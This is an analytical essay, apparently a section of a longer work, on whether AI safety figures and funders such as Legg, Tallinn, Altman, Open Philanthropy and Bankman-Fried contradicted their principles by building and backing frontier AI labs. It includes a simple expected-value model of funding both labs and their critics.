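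*Big Picture AI Safety* reports recurring criticisms that the field fed a race by supporting the leading companies and that it advocated an unhelpful pause. Three people called advocating a pause a mistake, while one favoured a pause. So people who regret the field's part in creating the labs may still disagree about what it should have done instead. The interviewee Daniel Filan thought something would have gone wrong if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. But he also thought the movement needed a balance between working inside companies and putting pressure on them from outside, and found it hard to tell which works better.

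McLean warns readers not to rely heavily on his figures. He chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, and could find no one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Not every subject came up in every conversation, so five is the minimum number who regretted the labs' existence, and the other twelve may not have approved of the labs. The interviews are good evidence that senior people disagreed, but they can't show what share of the field held each view, and they predate Anthropic's break with many of its former allies.

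In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues give more support to critics who see a single movement. They describe an "epistemic community" that grew out of effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They examined four ways it produces knowledge and recruits members: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They found that these reinforce one another, and that members spread the community's ideas through companies, universities and policy organisations.

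This account explains how people who never meet can come to share assumptions and a vocabulary, but it doesn't show that they share a rule about building AI. A career adviser may send one reader to Anthropic and another to a group that lobbies against it, though both learned to worry about AI from the same source. The choice of sites to study also favours the conclusion that the field is cohesive, since a community is most visible in its forums and prize competitions. Someone who studied the disputes between PauseAI and the labs might have stressed the divisions.

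Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analysed co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. Yet by the paper's keyword count, 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas had already argued, in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, that opinions about AI are too varied to sort into two camps. Co-authorship is also no test of whether people share an ideal, because they can write papers together while disagreeing about the labs, or agree about the labs without ever meeting.

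### Which ideal supports which charge

The charge that the field contradicted its own ideals is valid only if the ideal that was broken is the same one the field shared. Critics can make the field look guilty by combining two different ideals. They cite the 2023 statement to show that everyone from Hinton to Altman accepted the danger, then cite the frontier promise to show that somebody broke a promise. But the people who signed the 2023 statement promised nothing about the frontier by signing it, and whatever Amodei told Moskovitz, he wasn't speaking for Hinton.

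Applied consistently, most of these ideals support charges only against those who adopted them. Critics can hold OpenAI to its Charter and Anthropic to whatever assurances it gave, and they can ask a lab researcher who signed the 2025 statement to justify her job. Members of different factions signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but a signatory would contradict it only by ceasing to treat extinction as a serious risk.

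The principle of putting safety ahead of capabilities comes closest to supporting a charge against the field, because builders and campaigners can both accept it and it rules out some conduct. A critic would first have to say whether it forbids any acceleration of capabilities or only acceleration that outpaces safety. Many builders never accepted the stricter version. They did accept the looser one, but the critic would then have to show that the labs founded in the name of safety have done more for capabilities than for safety. That would show that a widely shared aim had failed. To show that anyone had contradicted it, the critic would also need to find people who held the aim and knew, or should have known, that their own work was defeating it.

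## Whether the same people and funders both warned and built

Across AI safety as a whole, there is little evidence of what people believed when they acted, but there is a good deal about the founders and funders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave interviews, wrote blog posts and emails, and have since talked about their reasons. A critic can use these records to check whether the people who warned about AI also started the labs, and what each of them believed at the time.

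The episodes fall into four kinds. In a *disagreement*, one party holds a principle and another acts against it. In a *change of mind*, one party does both at different times, having given up or adopted the principle in between. In a *deliberate hedge*, a party knowingly backs two efforts that work against each other, because it can't tell which will turn out well or because one pays for the other. In a *contradiction*, a party acts against a principle it holds at the time, without either of those reasons. Someone can think AI extremely dangerous and also think that they should build it, so fear of AI is not a principle in this sense.

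### DeepMind and its first backers

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had worried about AI for years. In a 2011 interview he called it his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also feared an arms race if companies and governments began to panic in secret.

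None of this committed Legg to staying out of AI development, and founding DeepMind was consistent with his views. Shortly before DeepMind began, he proposed a parent organisation that would back several teams trying to build human-level AI. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background, then concentrate on safety once a team made serious progress. When the interviewer asked whether researchers should learn to make AI provably safe before trying to build it, Legg replied that it is hard to make something safe when nobody knows how it will work.

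Safety work did come late at DeepMind. Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that the company made its first safety hire in about 2013. He said the researcher agreed to work on safety only part-time, fearing that giving up capabilities research would hurt his career. Legg thinks DeepMind sped up capabilities, though perhaps not by much, since other groups often had similar ideas at the same time. He also thinks it made safety research more respectable, and finds it hard to say what would have happened without the company. He is candid, but as a founder he may be biased about how much harm DeepMind did.

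Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's largest early backer, said in a 2009 talk that his biggest fear was that the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence takes off beyond ours, would be too long in coming, not that robots would rise up. *DeepMind and Google* reports that he supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million the company raised. Business Insider puts his investment at about $2.25 million, roughly the same sum, and recounts that Hassabis prepared for a year to catch his interest with a remark about chess.

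Thiel also gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, which then hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself. Both gifts suited someone who wanted technology to advance faster, so they don't show that he backed both sides. The two men's aims later diverged. Gizmodo reports that in a lecture in September 2025 Thiel described the modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

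Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, shared Yudkowsky's fear and invested in DeepMind anyway. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) describes him as a sceptic until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in March 2009. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a telephone conversation that both men edited, he credited the institute with bringing the problem to his attention and said that the AI developers he talked to weren't necessarily aware of it. His fund missed DeepMind's first round but invested in the next two, ending up with about 1% of the company, and he joined its board. He told Semafor he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care".

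Tallinn was supporting a plan of Hassabis's. He told the physicist Steve Hsu in April 2026 that Hassabis meant to build a comfortable lead in AI, stop at some point, and use the time gained to make the technology safer. The plan could work only if no rival was close behind.

Elon Musk was another investor who feared AI. *Book review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, suggests that Musk may have helped prompt Google to buy the company by boasting about his stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind himself, lost to Google in 2014, and turned against Hassabis. He still thought AI was dangerous but had changed his mind about who should lead.

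### OpenAI and Alexander's objection

Musk and Sam Altman launched OpenAI with several researchers in December 2015. That February, Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May he emailed Musk that he had concluded almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public when the two later fought in court.

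Builders still use this argument. In 2015, Google's AI effort included DeepMind, whose founders shared Altman's worry. Altman didn't contradict himself by founding a competitor, but his reasoning shows how one lab with safety-minded founders can become the reason for starting another.

Within a week, Scott Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?" attacked OpenAI's plan to share its research with everybody. He imagined a careful researcher, who needs extra time to make sure the AI is under control, and a careless one. If everyone has access to the same discoveries, the careless one will finish first, so the most careless person in the world would set the pace. Alexander granted that openness would be an advantage if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because nobody could dominate everyone else by being the only one to have it. His objection therefore depended on the forecasts that progress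 could be sudden and that control would be hard.

After someone sent the essay to Musk, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered it in a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published eight years later. He summarised the objection fairly and conceded that OpenAI ought to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and he thought sharing all the science was the right strategy for the time being because it would help with recruitment. Musk agreed with him.

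OpenAI was thus attracting researchers with a principle of openness that its leaders privately expected to abandon. This is the closest thing to bad faith in the company's early records. But it would be odd to cite it as a betrayal of safety, because the leaders had accepted a safety argument for becoming more secretive.

Alexander feared an open race more than a monopoly, while the founders feared a Google monopoly more. Seven years later, he wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that he still hadn't fully worked out what they had been thinking. Altman had offered the explanation that AI might save humanity from asteroids. Alexander compared the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk of catastrophe per century, 0.0001% from an asteroid and 10% from AI. By those figures, AI is a hundred thousand times more dangerous than asteroids. He allowed that the argument improves if "asteroids" also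 stands for plagues and nuclear war.

Musk later came closer to contradicting himself. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. That same month he registered a new AI company, xAI. The first model xAI released, that November, was weaker than GPT-4, so he kept to the letter's wording. But the pause was meant to give society time to catch up, and he spent that time preparing to compete.

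### Open Philanthropy's grant of 2017

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. It also wrote that it had disliked OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, which it thought might either reduce the danger or increase it. OpenAI had since published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy said it no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them.

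The same page disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers could therefore allow for the bias these ties might cause. The ties also make it hard to describe the people who warned about AI and the people who built it as two separate groups, at least in 2017.

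OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI has since reported that its non-profit received only about $130 million in donations. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant therefore made up more than a fifth of the total. This makes Open Philanthropy more responsible for what OpenAI became than the pledges would suggest, and makes it more believable that the money bought real influence.

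Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board a few months later. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had returned and Toner had lost her seat.

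Open Philanthropy had no rule against funding labs, so the grant did not break its principles. The funder deliberately hedged by helping a company it considered dangerous in return for a say in how the company behaved.

### From human feedback to ChatGPT

OpenAI's safety researchers did much of the early work on training AI with human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Christiano saw it as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. *What just happened?*, Ngo's history of these years, follows the method from simple behaviours in toy environments to InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

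The method needed capable models, which gave safety researchers a reason to build them. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers involved, told Mallaby that the team struggled to make language models obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. He then led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised processors. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company while Irving supported it, which would mean that safety researchers at the same lab disagreed about whether safety required bigger models.

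Irving, a safety researcher, then helped to spread the race from OpenAI to DeepMind. When he joined DeepMind, its leaders doubted that a machine could become intelligent by learning from text alone. According to Mallaby, Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than its last published one. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he made it clear that they needed to do better. In 2020 he helped to start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback.

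By 2021, John Schulman was working at OpenAI on WebGPT, a model that searched the internet to answer questions. Ngo, who joined that year, remembers him presenting it as alignment research because a model that can look things up might be more honest. This attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. One person on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the training with human feedback, and OpenAI left out the unreliable browsing. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI.

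Christiano doubts that human feedback had much to do with this. He argues that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good dialogues. In reply, Ngo quotes OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. This counts against Christiano only if the larger model had also learned from good examples. Ngo adds a note to the quotation saying that it had, but in the original sentence OpenAI calls it only a GPT-3 model. If it was plain GPT-3, the comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from that of imitation, because InstructGPT's training included both.

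Ngo also points to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says had no training with human feedback and produced "fairly unhinged" answers. But Bing may have differed from ChatGPT in other ways. Hassabis's account supports Ngo's side better. He had expected reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to be too easy to work on Sparrow, saw it succeed, and concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Human feedback probably did help turn language models into products that people liked, but it is harder to say how much later somebody else would have used it for that purpose.

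Christiano and his critics disagree about the effects of the research. The researchers who joined WebGPT to make models more honest did what they thought would help. Any who privately believed they were mainly improving a product, but defended the work as putting safety first, would have broken their own principle. Ngo suspects that many people talked themselves into such projects, but those who sincerely fooled themselves would not have known they were breaking a principle.

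Altman is a harder case, because his plans for chip factories would have added to the overhang of unused computing power he had said he wanted to reduce. Ngo notes that he made the overhang argument in a blog post as well as in person, so critics can hold him to it. If he still accepted the argument when he sought money for the factories, he was acting against a reason he had given for OpenAI's speed. But he may have changed his mind by then, or never have believed the argument, and his public statements aren't enough to tell which.

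### Anthropic's first investors

The seven people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021 distrusted OpenAI's leaders on safety. According to Nolan, some former employees said that personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei also contributed. Amodei's work had helped put OpenAI in the lead. Ngo complains that Amodei's early racing for OpenAI did much to create the problem he now claims to be solving by racing for Anthropic. Amodei could answer that the experience taught him whom not to trust with the lead. Anthropic was also a hedge, since it added a competitor in the hope of improving how the others behaved.

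Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving, and led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. Tallinn told Semafor that he had been glad to see a company focused on safety but had also thought "this is proliferation". At around that time he discussed the investment with Yudkowsky and Soares. He hesitated because he worried that investing would signal approval, but he went ahead despite these concerns.

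Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, had much the same fear as one of Anthropic's investors but turned down a chance to invest in the company. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in its favour.

Anthropic's next round, in April 2022, was far larger, at $580 million. Alexander wrote that most of it came from rationalists and effective altruists convinced by the company's concern for safety. Most of it came from one of them, Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought shares for $500 million. That was 86% of the round and 71% of all the money raised in the first two rounds. His charitable fund was also making grants for AI safety that year. FTX collapsed in November, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding its customers.

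Bankman-Fried's shares carried no votes, so he can't have been buying the kind of influence Open Philanthropy had sought at OpenAI. He may have been hedging, or just expected a profit. Either way, a purchase of this size by one man is poor evidence of what effective altruists generally wanted, although few of them objected in public.

### The episodes sorted

| Episode | What the party believed then | Kind |
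|---|---|---|
| Thiel funds DeepMind | Technology is advancing too slowly | Disagreement, with those who feared AI |
| Legg co-founds DeepMind | AI could end humanity, and safety work can intensify once a team gets close | Deliberate hedge |
| Tallinn invests in DeepMind | Investors who care should replace those who don't | Deliberate hedge |
| Musk backs DeepMind, then helps to found a rival | AI is dangerous, and Hassabis shouldn't lead | Change of mind about who should lead |
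| Altman co-founds OpenAI | AI is coming anyway, and Google shouldn't be first | Disagreement, with Alexander |
| OpenAI recruits on openness | It should share less as AI gets closer | Acting against a professed principle, though one about openness |
| Open Philanthropy funds OpenAI | A board seat is worth the help it gives a lab | Deliberate hedge |
| Safety researchers build WebGPT | Browsing will make models more honest | Disagreement, with critics such as Ngo |
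| Altman seeks money for chip factories | Unclear | Change of mind, or acting against a principle |
| Amodei co-founds Anthropic | Races are dangerous, but a careful rival can improve them | Deliberate hedge |
| Tallinn funds Anthropic | It is the most careful lab, and also proliferation | Deliberate hedge |
| Bankman-Fried funds Anthropic | AI safety deserves money | Deliberate hedge, or ordinary investment |
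| Musk signs the pause letter and starts xAI | Labs should pause | Close to acting against a principle he then held |

Most of the people in the table had both warned about AI and helped build it, so they can't defend themselves by saying that the warnings came from someone else. Yet hardly any of them clearly broke a principle they held at the time. A sceptic may reply that calling this a "hedge" is generous, since anyone who has backed both sides can later claim to have done so on purpose. A better test than claimed intentions is whether the second bet improved on the first.

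### When funding both sides is a hedge

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that a new lab will cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and a 40% chance that it will raise the risk by 2. The expected change from funding it is

> 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × (+2) = −0.4

so the lab is worth funding if nothing better is available. The funder now considers a second grant, to the lab's critics. Its value depends on whether the critics can tell a helpful lab from a harmful one.

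| What the funder supports | Change if the lab helps (60%) | Change if the lab harms (40%) | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab alone | −2 | +2 | −0.4 |
| The lab and discriminating critics | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| The lab and indiscriminate critics | −1 | +1 | −0.2 |
| The lab and critics who cancel its effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Discriminating critics expose reckless decisions and mostly leave good ones alone. They slow a helpful lab a little but prevent most of the damage a harmful one would do, so the two grants together achieve more than the first alone. Indiscriminate critics obstruct whatever the lab does. They halve its good and bad effects alike, so the second grant cancels half the effect of the first. In the last row, the two grants together have no net effect.

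More generally, let *h* be the harm that the critics prevent if the lab is harmful, and *b* the benefit that they destroy if it is helpful. The second grant is worth making, leaving its cost aside, only if

> 0.4*h* > 0.6*b*

which means that the critics must prevent more than one and a half times as much harm as the benefit they destroy. Critics who prevent and destroy equal amounts fail this test. They would pass it if the funder thought the lab more likely to do harm than good, but then it would have been a mistake to fund the lab.

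Indiscriminate critics rule out the worst result, but that doesn't make them useful insurance for a funder who cares only about the probability of catastrophe. People insure their houses, although they lose money on average, because losing a house hurts far more than paying the premiums. This funder has no such reason to accept a worse average. If the risk starts at 10%, funding the lab alone leaves it at either 8% or 12%, and given the funder's uncertainty the overall chance is 9.6%. Adding indiscriminate critics narrows the possible results to 9% or 11% but raises the overall chance to 9.8%.

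Critics can also be worth funding for what they find out. If they could discover which kind of lab it was before the lab had any effect, and the funder could then withdraw, the expected change would be 0.6 × (−2), or −1.2. But funders can rarely take back money that has helped start a company.

### Tallinn's bets

Tallinn has described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He can follow this policy without thinking the labs do more good than harm. He believes prominent founders have no trouble raising money, and that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start if he had not. If he is right, his investment changed little about the lab, and any money he earns from it is a gain for safety. His grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which accounts for about half of his giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024.

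He also expects that if AI advances quickly, his shares will rise in value just as safety work becomes more urgent. An opponent of smoking could hold tobacco shares for the same reason, so that she has more money for her campaign when the industry does well.

Tallinn can't easily sell shares in private companies, which is the weakness of this plan. He admits that his policy doesn't work well if powerful AI arrives very soon, which is when he would want the money most. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 should help once its early investors are free to sell.

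Tallinn's claim that others would have funded Anthropic is harder to test. One critic suggested to him that the company would have struggled more if the whole community had refused its support, since it also needed staff and goodwill. Tallinn answered that the founders would have raised as much without him, perhaps on better terms, but that they didn't want investors who cared only about profit. He conceded that sympathetic investors might have helped with early recruitment.

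Tallinn concedes more to an argument from decision theory. Under functional decision theory, people should choose as if they were setting a policy for everyone who reasons as they do. Tallinn noticed that his policy resembled those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, and accepted that criticising him on these grounds was fair. Wei Dai, whose refusal to invest had prompted the concession, doesn't think the theory applies. He suspects that people differ too much for one person's choice to settle another's, and he relies on common-sense ethics instead. Ngo doesn't use the theory but similarly advises people to assume they are choosing for many others, if only because others will copy them. On any of these views, "someone else would have done it" is a weaker excuse when that person might have been a friend with the same worries.

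Tallinn's two best-known investments also worked against each other. He told Hsu that Hassabis had planned to build a lead and then stop, and that this plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed. Tallinn was an investor in DeepMind while Hassabis was pursuing the plan, and he later led Anthropic's first funding round. By then Google had bought out DeepMind's investors and OpenAI had already ended any comfortable lead, so Anthropic's arrival may have made only a small difference.

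Tallinn didn't gain much control over Anthropic either. He refused a seat on its board because it would have conflicted with his work for the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, and he argued for giving the seat to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. When the institute published its pause letter in 2023, Anthropic didn't sign. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. In the terms of the example, Tallinn had paid for both a lab and its critics, but the critics prevented little harm because the lab could ignore them.

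"Plan A failed," he told Semafor. He still considered Anthropic far more careful than its rivals, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be doing such work. He had changed his mind about strategy, and his grants and public statements since then are consistent with that. Keeping his shares doesn't conflict with campaigning for a pause, since selling them would only pass them to another owner. Investing in a new frontier lab today would be harder to reconcile with that campaign.

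### Open Philanthropy's bets

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has also funded both labs and critics. Besides funding OpenAI, it gave several million dollars to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and, in 2022, more than $5 million to the Center for AI Safety, which led *The MisAnthropic Statement* four years later. It can't use Tallinn's main argument, because a grant to a non-profit earns no money that could be spent on safety.

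These grants look like a hedge only in hindsight. When Open Philanthropy made them, the institute worked mainly on the mathematics of AI alignment, the center concentrated on research and training new researchers, and neither was campaigning against the labs. A hedge has to be deliberate, and Open Philanthropy funded people who came to disagree years later. Moskovitz's personal stake in Anthropic does give him an interest in the outcome, so outsiders have reason to watch how Open Philanthropy treats Anthropic's critics.

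The seat on OpenAI's board was a hedge from the beginning, and in theory a better one than a grant to outside critics. A director can leave a well-run lab alone and restrain a reckless one, so she might prevent a great deal of harm while sacrificing little benefit. If she could always stop the harm in the example, the expected change would be −1.2. If she succeeded only one time in four, she would prevent half a point of harm on average, and the expected change would be −0.6, which is still better than funding the lab without a seat.

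The events of November 2023 suggest the lower figure is more accurate. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but they could not run OpenAI without its employees. By then many employees had a financial stake in the company's growth, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. In 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit funded by donations, Open Philanthropy had more reason to expect a seat on the board would be enough.
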